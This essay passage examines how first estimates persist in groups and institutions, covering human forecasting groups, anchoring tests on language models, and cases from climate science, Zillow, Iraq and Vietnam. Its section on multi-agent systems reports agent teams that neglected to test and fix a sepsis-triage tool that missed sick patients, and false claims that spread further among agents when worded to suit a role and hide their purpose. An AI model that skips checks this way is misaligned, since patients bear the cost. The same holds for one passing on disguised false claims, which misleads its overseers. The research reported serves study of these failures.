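Differences in rank add a difficulty that these groups of strangers didn't have. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", to discuss decisions such as whom to promote. In one condition, an AI regularly posted counterarguments. In another, the junior could also privately send the AI an objection, which it reworded and posted as its own.

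The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. Passing on the juniors' objections increased their participation, but they felt less safe speaking up and less satisfied. Hiding where an objection came from may also make it easier to dismiss. The colonel may ignore evidence from a captain who has seen the missing guns if it arrives as one more automated question. Lee and colleagues studied the members' experience, and their results don't show whether either method would stop a group from following a wrong number.

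### Groups that start from a model's forecast

Forecasting meetings are closer to the gun count because the group starts from a number and ends with one. In *Influence of differentiated roles on group forecasting accuracy*, Önkal, Lawrence and Sayım (2011) compared consensus forecasts reached through discussion with simple averages of individual forecasts. Group members played roles from different parts of a company. Both methods tended to produce optimistic forecasts, as one would expect if members shared the optimism before they met. The researchers still thought discussion might be an efficient way to reveal and resolve conflicting motives.

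In a second experiment, Önkal, Sayım and Lawrence (*Wisdom of group forecasts*, 2012) compared groups whose members had such roles with groups whose members had none. The groups with roles left more of the model's forecasts unchanged and made significantly smaller changes to the rest. Their members were strongly committed to their roles but agreed less with their own groups' forecasts.

This resembles the chat groups that used the machine's answer to break a tie. If sales wants a higher figure and production a lower one, both can accept the model's forecast as a compromise without conceding to the other. Military staff sections also have their own roles and interests, so a staff meeting might keep the machine's number for the same reason. But the experiment compared groups only with other groups, so it doesn't show that a meeting stays closer to the model than one person would. It also doesn't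 show that staying close made the forecasts worse.

### Anchoring in language models

Some staff work may soon pass between AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. These models can anchor too. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six open models and found that numbers in the prompt mostly shifted their answers in the expected direction, but by very different amounts.

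No single anchoring index describes language models in general. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) uses 2,430 versions of one experiment to show how researchers' choices can lead them to different conclusions. The versions differ in the model, the instructions, the distance of the anchor, how the prompt presented it, the question and the treatment of extreme answers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, reports that earlier studies also disagree. One team found less anchoring in larger models and in models that reason before answering. Another found that stronger GPT models anchored even when instructed to ignore the number.

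A model's confidence may explain some of this variation. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reviews research showing that models can resist an anchor when they are confident, even if they are wrong, but remain susceptible when they are unsure, even if they are right. A model may be confident about the height of a famous mountain, but it has no prior knowledge of how many guns are in a valley this morning. Tests on well-known facts may therefore understate how far a count of 120 would pull its estimate.

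Jhang designed a test that separates anchoring from sensible trust. A model sees the same number described either as the output of a random generator or as coming from a reliable source. The high anchor is 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor is the true value divided by 1.5. The index uses logarithms, so that large and small quantities count equally:

index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

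For 200 guns, the anchors would be 300 and 133. A model that answered 220 and 180 would have an index of about 0.25. If the index were 0.25 under both descriptions, a random number would be shifting the model's answers as much as a report from a reliable source. If it were 0 for the random number and 0.25 for the reliable source, the anchor would be affecting the answers only when it was attributed to the reliable source.

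Jhang found that asking a model for several estimates and averaging them, as one might with a group of people, doesn't reliably reduce errors of judgment. On one set of probability problems, asking a model to attach weights to its estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for the estimates alone. When a model gives five estimates in one answer, they aren't independent, because it writes each after seeing the ones before it.

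### Copies of one model, and guesses that become facts

Separate copies of a model have a similar problem. Because they have the same training, they tend to misread the same image or sentence in the same way, even when their instructions give them different job titles. If each copy is typically off by 50 guns and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average of five copies is still typically off by about 48. If five people were each typically off by 50 but their errors were independent, their average would typically be off by about 22. The experiments in which language models argued over rough quantities showed that debate doesn't make their errors independent.

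Agents can also share an error because one of them passed it on. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents take one another's outputs as premises, how repetition makes a claim seem better supported, and how the system stores and reuses unverified claims.

An agent that writes summaries can make a guess look like an established fact without adding anything false. Suppose an image-reading agent reports "about 120 guns, with a third of the area under cloud". A summarising agent shortens this to "the enemy has 120 guns" and files it. An ammunition agent retrieves the summary and orders 4,800 rounds. An hour later, the summarising agent reads both files and writes that two sections are planning on 120 guns. Each step is a reasonable reading of the one before, but the guess now looks like a fact with two sources. People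 retelling forecasts lost most of the information about reliability in the same way. An agent can repeat the cycle every few minutes, and unless agents record in each file where the 120 came from, later agents can't tell that both files rely on the same estimate.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that one false statement can become a consensus in a team of agents. The paper models the spread much as epidemiologists model an infection. An error grows at first if

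β × ρ > δ

where β is the rate at which an agent passes the error to another, δ is the rate at which agents correct it, and ρ measures how densely the messages connect them. Take five agents with β at 0.1 and δ at 0.3. If all of them read one another's messages, ρ is 4, and the error spreads because 0.4 is more than 0.3. If four of them communicate only with a coordinator, ρ is 2, and the error dies out because 0.2 is less than 0.3. The second arrangement has a weak point, though, since the paper also found that errors do much more damage when they start at a central agent. The summarising agent is often the central one.

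In most settings, a false statement that the researchers simply inserted hardly spread. It spread far more when they worded it to suit the role of the agent sending it and hid its purpose. An honest mistake by a counting system already fits its sender's role, because reporting gun counts is the system's job. Late corrections worked less well because the agents had by then written a lot of material that relied on the error. Detecting an error did not reliably stop it from spreading unless the multi-agent system also removed or isolated the material that relied on it.

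### AI teams that check less

Agents in a team may also fail to look for an error that they would have found alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose which to favour.

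Teams usually caught fewer cases than single agents. With a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with two of the other models and at most 5 points with the remaining two. But in a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the Mythos preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, is therefore a poor predictor of how a team will perform.

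Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to others. Each programmer in a team wrote one part of the software. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole system on real data, less likely to notice that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they noticed it. In a statistical model, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the model accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points.

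That probably overstates how well the explanation works. Another language model judged from the records whether the agents had tested, noticed and fixed the problem, and it had access to the outcome of each run. It had to quote evidence for every judgment, but it may still have searched harder for mistakes in the bad runs. In the recommender task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

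Several common remedies did not reliably help, including a group chat and having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Teams did best when the manager wrote a document setting out what the whole system had to achieve and also made one agent responsible for safety, with permission to change any part of the software. In the sepsis task, this combination raised the score by about 32 points over an ordinary team, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone and 15 for the document alone. The document had little effect on how often agents tested the system, and seems to have worked by making them more cautious. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored lower on ethics than a single agent, but scored higher than the single agent once an independent ethics lead was added. For most of the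 other models, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller to begin with.

None of these tasks began with a wrong number, and in the sepsis task a better safety score meant a different balance between lives and money, not a more accurate estimate. Still, a team of planning agents could divide up the rounds, trucks and bridge crossing as the staff sections did, and each agent could do its own job perfectly without reopening the images. A review of the ammunition agent's arithmetic would find no errors. The equivalent of the safety lead would be one agent, or preferably one officer, with the job of tracing the 120 to its source and the authority to change it in every section's figures.

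## Recorded cases of a first number that lasted

Experiments on anchoring last minutes or hours, so they can't show what happens to a number that an institution uses for years. Four cases have longer records: a range for global warming, automated house valuations, the American estimates of Iraq's weapons, and a count of enemy forces in Vietnam. The questions for each case are what produced the number, who reused it, whether they revised it or started afresh, and whether something other than anchoring could have kept it in place. Only the warming range and the house valuations began with computers. People produced the Iraq and Vietnam estimates, which show how organisations pass on a judgment or defend a number.

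### The range for global warming

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In July 1979 nine scientists, including Charney and Arakawa, met for five days to assess it for the White House science office. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and most probably near 3 °C.

Charney and colleagues had five results from two families of computer models, and only one of the five was in print. Syukuro Manabe's team had computed warmings of 2 to 3 °C, and James Hansen's team had computed 3.5 and 3.9 °C. They thought that Manabe's models underestimated some of the ways in which warming causes more warming, such as the melting of snow that reflects sunlight, and that Hansen's overestimated them. So they took 2 °C as a lower bound and 3.5 °C, from the more realistic of Hansen's runs,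 as an upper bound. Then they subtracted 0.5 at the bottom and added 1 at the top, where they were less sure about high clouds. The final bounds of 1.5 and 4.5 °C, which they called "at best informed guesses", were computed numbers that people had adjusted, much as the intelligence officer adjusts the count of 120 guns.

The group also had a check from simpler models:

warming = extra heating ÷ feedback parameter

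Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre. The feedback parameter measures how much more heat the Earth loses for each degree it warms, and the group put it between 0.9 and 2.5, most likely 1.7. Dividing the heating by this parameter gives a warming of 1.6 to 4.5 °C, most likely 2.4 °C. The close match is partial confirmation at best, because the same nine people chose both sets of margins and both kinds of model treat water vapour in a similar way.

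A second American panel re-examined the question with newer research and kept the range in the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1982). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, then adopted the range.

| Report | Range (°C) | Central estimate (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Charney group, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 | 3 |
| IPCC, 1990 and 1995 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 |
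| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5 | none |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5 | 3 |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | none |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4 | 3 |

*Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* describes the range as having "stalled" for more than 35 years, although the range changed in 2007. The 1990 report is better evidence that the range had become a baseline. It lowered the central estimate by half a degree but left both ends where they were. A new range built around the new centre would probably have moved at least one end.

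The range kept the same numbers while its meaning changed. Charney and colleagues gave 3 °C a "probable error" of 1.5 °C, which in statistics means an even chance that the true value lies within 1.5 °C of the estimate. By 2013 the IPCC was calling the same range "likely", which it defines as a chance of at least 66 percent. On a bell curve, that would cut the standard deviation from about 2.2 °C to 1.6 °C. The Charney group may have used the term loosely, but scientists could become more confident without changing the range.

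Van der Sluijs and colleagues (1998) built their argument on this flexibility, calling the range an "anchoring device". Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, presents their study as a case of an unusually stable boundary object, a concept that different groups share but use in their own ways. Modellers could keep changing their ideas about clouds while policymakers kept a familiar range. This differs from Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring because it explains the range's stability by its usefulness and doesn't require that anyone adjusted too little from a first number.

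Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, use "anchored" in a sense closer to the psychological one. They argue that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, which then become anchored in policymakers' minds, while more extreme possibilities get too little attention. Policymakers could then underestimate the likely damage, because damage rises faster than temperature. For example, if damage grew with the square of warming, and warming of 1.5, 3 and 4.5 °C were equally likely, the average damage would be 17 percent higher than the damage at 3 °C.

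The reply to the anchoring argument is that other evidence pointed to much the same answer. *Climate Sensitivity*, by And Then There's Physics, explains that a large group of scientists in 2020 combined the physics of feedbacks, the warming since industrialisation and the climates of the distant past. Their likely range ran from just above 2 °C to about 4.5 °C, with little support for anything below 2 °C. The evidence from ancient climates did not come from Manabe's or Hansen's computers. But the people who study those climates knew the familiar range, like radar officers who have already seen the count of 120. The method also matters, since Nic Lewis combined the evidence in his own way and got a much lower estimate.

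The IPCC's 2021 report halved the width of the likely range for climate sensitivity, from 3 °C to 1.5 °C. Skeptical Science quotes the report's "very likely" range of 2 to 5 °C, which has at least a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. Because that range is as wide as the one from 1979, it could give the mistaken impression that the estimate had not improved.

The experts eventually moved both ends of the range, but the central estimate is still the Charney group's 3 °C. Someone who had copied that figure for four decades without reading anything new would agree with the IPCC today. The record suggests that later panels started from the old range, but it doesn't show that they gave it too much weight.

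### Zillow's house valuations

Zillow, an American property website, displays an automated valuation for about 104 million homes. Owners can look at it before choosing an asking price. Once a home is for sale, Zillow's algorithm uses the asking price to update the valuation, which buyers see just below the price. The sale price is then used to value similar homes nearby. In principle, an error in the first valuation could influence the asking and sale prices, which would then seem to confirm it.

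*Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) tracked about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh for two years. A high valuation and a high asking price may go together simply because the house is good. To isolate the valuation's influence, the study used three occasions in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm and valuations suddenly jumped. The houses had not changed, so if asking prices followed the jumps, the valuations were probably the cause.

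A Zillow valuation 1 percent higher raised the asking price by 0.73 percent, or by 0.58 percent among homes listed within about a month of a change. For a given asking price, it raised the sale price by only 0.08 percent, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the June change. If Zillow valued a $500,000 house $50,000 too high, the owner would ask about $37,000 more, but a buyer facing a given asking price would pay only about $4,000 more.

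The 0.73 is comparable to the weight w, but it doesn't measure anchoring. Zillow put the median error of its valuations at 6.9 percent for homes not yet for sale, so a sensible owner would give them considerable weight. Owners also have an interest in agreeing with a high valuation. In *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, Yu found that sale prices in the Philadelphia area responded to outside shocks to the valuation, and that buyers and sellers relied on it more when their private information made agreement harder. Like the chat groups that let the machine break a tie, they may have wanted a number that both could accept.

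Zillow reports a median error of 1.9 percent in its estimates for homes on the market. Part of that accuracy presumably comes from using the asking price, which may itself have been influenced by an earlier Zillow estimate.

Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 similar houses with a correct price of 100 to see how the loop affects an error. Only an error common to all the houses moved the market. When they raised all the valuations in a single week, by an average of 20 percent, asking and sale prices jumped, fell quickly, and were back to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. Each step in the chain passed on only part of the error, so the error shrank, as the gun count's error did over repeated revisions.

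The simulation makes this recovery somewhat too easy. Every simulated owner combines the valuation with a correct idea of what the house would sell for without it. The asking price also affects the sale price only through the updated valuation. In the real data, a 1 percent higher asking price went with a 0.94 percent higher sale price, though Fu and colleagues didn't establish how much of that link is causal. If all of it were, a valuation 1 percent too high would raise the sale price by about 0.7 percent through the asking price alone, and by about 0.8 percent in total. The error would still fade, because the sale price would rise by less than the valuation error, but it would fade more slowly.

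The start of the COVID-19 pandemic provided a test with real home prices. In some postal areas, homes already on the market in March 2020 sold for more than expected relative to their asking prices, and in others for less. Among homes listed later, asking prices were 4 to 5 percent higher in the first group of areas from May to August. By the end of the year, the gap was 2 to 3 percent and no longer statistically significant. The gap in valuations made just before listing fell from 5.6 percent in March and April to 2.1 percent in September and October, then rose to 4.0 percent, although the last two figures were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These results are good evidence that the initial disturbance didn't grow, but weaker evidence that it vanished.

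Zillow is also more likely to remove a valuation that is far from the asking price, and in the simulation this sped up the recovery. A headquarters should be wary of copying this, because if the system reports 120 guns and the officers estimate 200, the disagreement is a good reason to send a drone, and hiding the 120 would conceal it. A headquarters also doesn't have 60 weeks for errors to fade, or thousands of sales to correct them.

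### Layering in the Iraq estimates

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate stating that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee published a report of more than 500 pages on the failure in July 2004. Paul Kerr (2004) writes in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the committee found these judgments either overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them.

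One fault it identified was "layering", in which analysts built new assessments on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. The judgments about mobile biological laboratories show how this can happen. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, described laboratories on trailers that could make biological agents. German officials questioned him, and American analysts worked from reports of what he had said. By 2002 the joint estimate stated flatly that Iraq had such facilities. It added that they could probably produce as much agent in three to six months as Iraq had made in total before the 1991 Gulf War. It also judged that most parts of the biological programme were larger and more advanced than before that war.

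Curveball had made the laboratories up. The production figure may have been a reasonable calculation for the trailers he described, just as 4,800 rounds is correct for 120 guns. The word "probably" in the estimate applied to how much the trailers could produce, not to whether they existed.

Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts think it 80 percent likely that the laboratories exist, 80 percent likely that they work if they exist, and 80 percent likely that Iraq is using them if they work. The chance that Iraq is using working laboratories is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. An analyst who treats the first two judgments as settled will report 80 percent, even without any anchoring.

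The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that when officials spoke in public, they dropped the caveats and probabilities that were still in the intelligence assessments. People in the voice-message experiments left out the same kind of information in a single retelling, but they had no stake in how alarming the message was.

Political pressure is one rival explanation for the estimate itself. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the shift from earlier assessments to the October 2002 one "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The Heritage Foundation replies that the Senate report offers no evidence that political influence shaped the analysis. Senator Rockefeller, a member of the committee behind that report, considered the administration's frightening public statements a form of pressure. Analysts also had a legitimate reason to be suspicious, since Iraq had hidden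 weapons programmes before.

Anchoring alone doesn't explain the shift well. Analysts who stuck too closely to their earlier assessments would have changed them too little in 2002, but they changed them a great deal. The case is better evidence of uncertainty disappearing between one judgment and the next. Because the original source was a human defector, the case also can't show whether analysts would have trusted a machine more or less.

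### The count of enemy forces in Vietnam

The dispute over Vietnam is the closest of the four cases to the gun count, because it concerned enemy strength. In 1967 the American military headquarters in Saigon put enemy strength at just under 300,000. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), including Sam Adams, thought it was much higher. Blood describes three conferences that year, in Honolulu, at CIA headquarters in Langley and in Saigon, where the two sides argued over the numbers and who counted as the enemy.

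They eventually agreed on a joint estimate. A table in CIA's *The 'Order of Battle' Problem* lists it next to the headquarters' figures.

| Category | Military headquarters | Agreed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Main and local forces | 116,552 | 119,000 |
| Administrative services | 25,753 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 112,760 | 70,000–90,000 |
| Self-defence forces | no separate figure | no figure |
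| Political cadre | 39,175 | 75,000–85,000 |
| Total | 294,240 | 299,000–334,000 |

The category estimates changed far more than the total. Three categories rose by a combined 48,000 to 63,000, and the estimate for political cadre about doubled. But the guerrilla estimate fell by 23,000 to 43,000, and the new total included no number for the self-defence forces, who were mostly part-time village militia. The low end of the new total was less than 5,000 above the old total. This is what one would expect if the negotiators had started from a total and made the categories fit, though separate revisions could have cancelled out by chance.

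Some of the disagreement was about definitions. A commander who wants to know how many soldiers might attack a base can reasonably leave out village militia, but a count of the people planting mines has to include them. Readers are misled if they keep comparing totals after the definition changes.

After the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam in early 1968, the CIA reopened the question. Wheeler (1968), in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, told the defense secretary that the agency was about to propose 480,000 to 615,000, roughly twice the agreed figures. He complained that it was relying on "essentially the same evidence" as before. The CIA explained that most of the increase came from forces that had existed all along but that earlier estimates had left out. Most categories had shrunk since 1966.

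Wheeler was treating the agreed estimate as a baseline, so anyone who wanted to change it needed new evidence. Analysts who start afresh ask what all the evidence supports, and they give full weight to old evidence they had wrongly set aside. Wheeler's approach stops people from reopening a settled argument every month, but it also protects mistakes in how they first read the evidence. Because the corrected total was about double the old one, readers might also have thought that the enemy force had doubled in size.

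There is direct evidence for a different explanation in a cable that George Carver, the CIA's senior Vietnam official, sent from Saigon in September 1967. The agency's own history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, reports that Carver had concluded that General Westmoreland, the American commander, had in effect ordered his staff not to let the total exceed 300,000. The apparent reason was that a higher figure would bring unacceptable criticism from the press. Carver added that the order made serious discussion of the evidence impossible.

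A ceiling and an anchor can produce the same total, but an anchored officer believes the estimate, while an officer under a ceiling may write 300,000 and privately believe 450,000. An anchor also draws both higher and lower estimates toward it, whereas this order blocked only increases. Blood's account fits a ceiling better too, since the two sides had seemed close to agreement early in 1967 and began to disagree after the leadership of military intelligence in Saigon changed.

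Historians still dispute the motives. In a 1975 article listed in Moïse's bibliography of the dispute, Adams charged that military intelligence had deliberately underestimated the enemy to keep up optimism about the war. The CIA answered complaints about its own conduct by noting that Adams had attended the Honolulu conference, helped to draft the joint estimate and put his case to most of the agency's senior officers concerned. But letting an analyst argue his case does little good if the total can't be changed. Written unaided estimates wouldn't help either if officers are under orders about what the answer may be, though they would leave a record of what the officers had believed.

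Anchoring may also have played some part. Negotiators who had worked for months with a total near 300,000 might have seen 330,000 as a bold concession. We can't separate the effect of anchoring from that of the pressure using the surviving documents, because nobody recorded what the negotiators would have estimated if they had never seen the number and had no orders.

### Why lasting numbers are a poor sample

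A single case can show that something is possible, but cases are a poor guide to how often it happens. Some of these cases would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory. An experimenter can't follow a range for decades while its ends stay the same and its meaning changes, or make participants fear newspaper coverage. Zillow's loop also needs thousands of people with their own money at stake.

People study the warming range and the Vietnam total partly because they lasted, so these cases don't show how often first estimates survive. If staffs produced 1,000 first estimates in a year, a historian could find three that survived unchanged whether 30 had survived or 900.

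Official inquiries further distort the record because they usually follow failures. If 100 estimates lasted and 80 of them were right, investigators might examine only the 20 that were wrong, and their readers could conclude that a lasting number is usually wrong. Inquiries alone also can't show how much a fault contributed to a failure, because analysts may have layered one judgment on another in many correct estimates that no committee investigated.

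The Zillow study largely avoids this problem. Fu and colleagues collected data on nearly all the homes in three cities, rather than selecting valuations that had lasted, and they found an error that faded. But only about 43,000 of the 800,000 homes came up for sale. Some owners may have decided to sell because their valuation was high, or to stay because it was low, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't study this choice.

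To find out how often first numbers last on a staff, a researcher would need a list of them made before anyone knew what became of them. The researcher could list every machine estimate from the first day of a training exercise, pick some at random and trace each one through the later documents. Exercises suit this because the organisers know how many guns the enemy really has.
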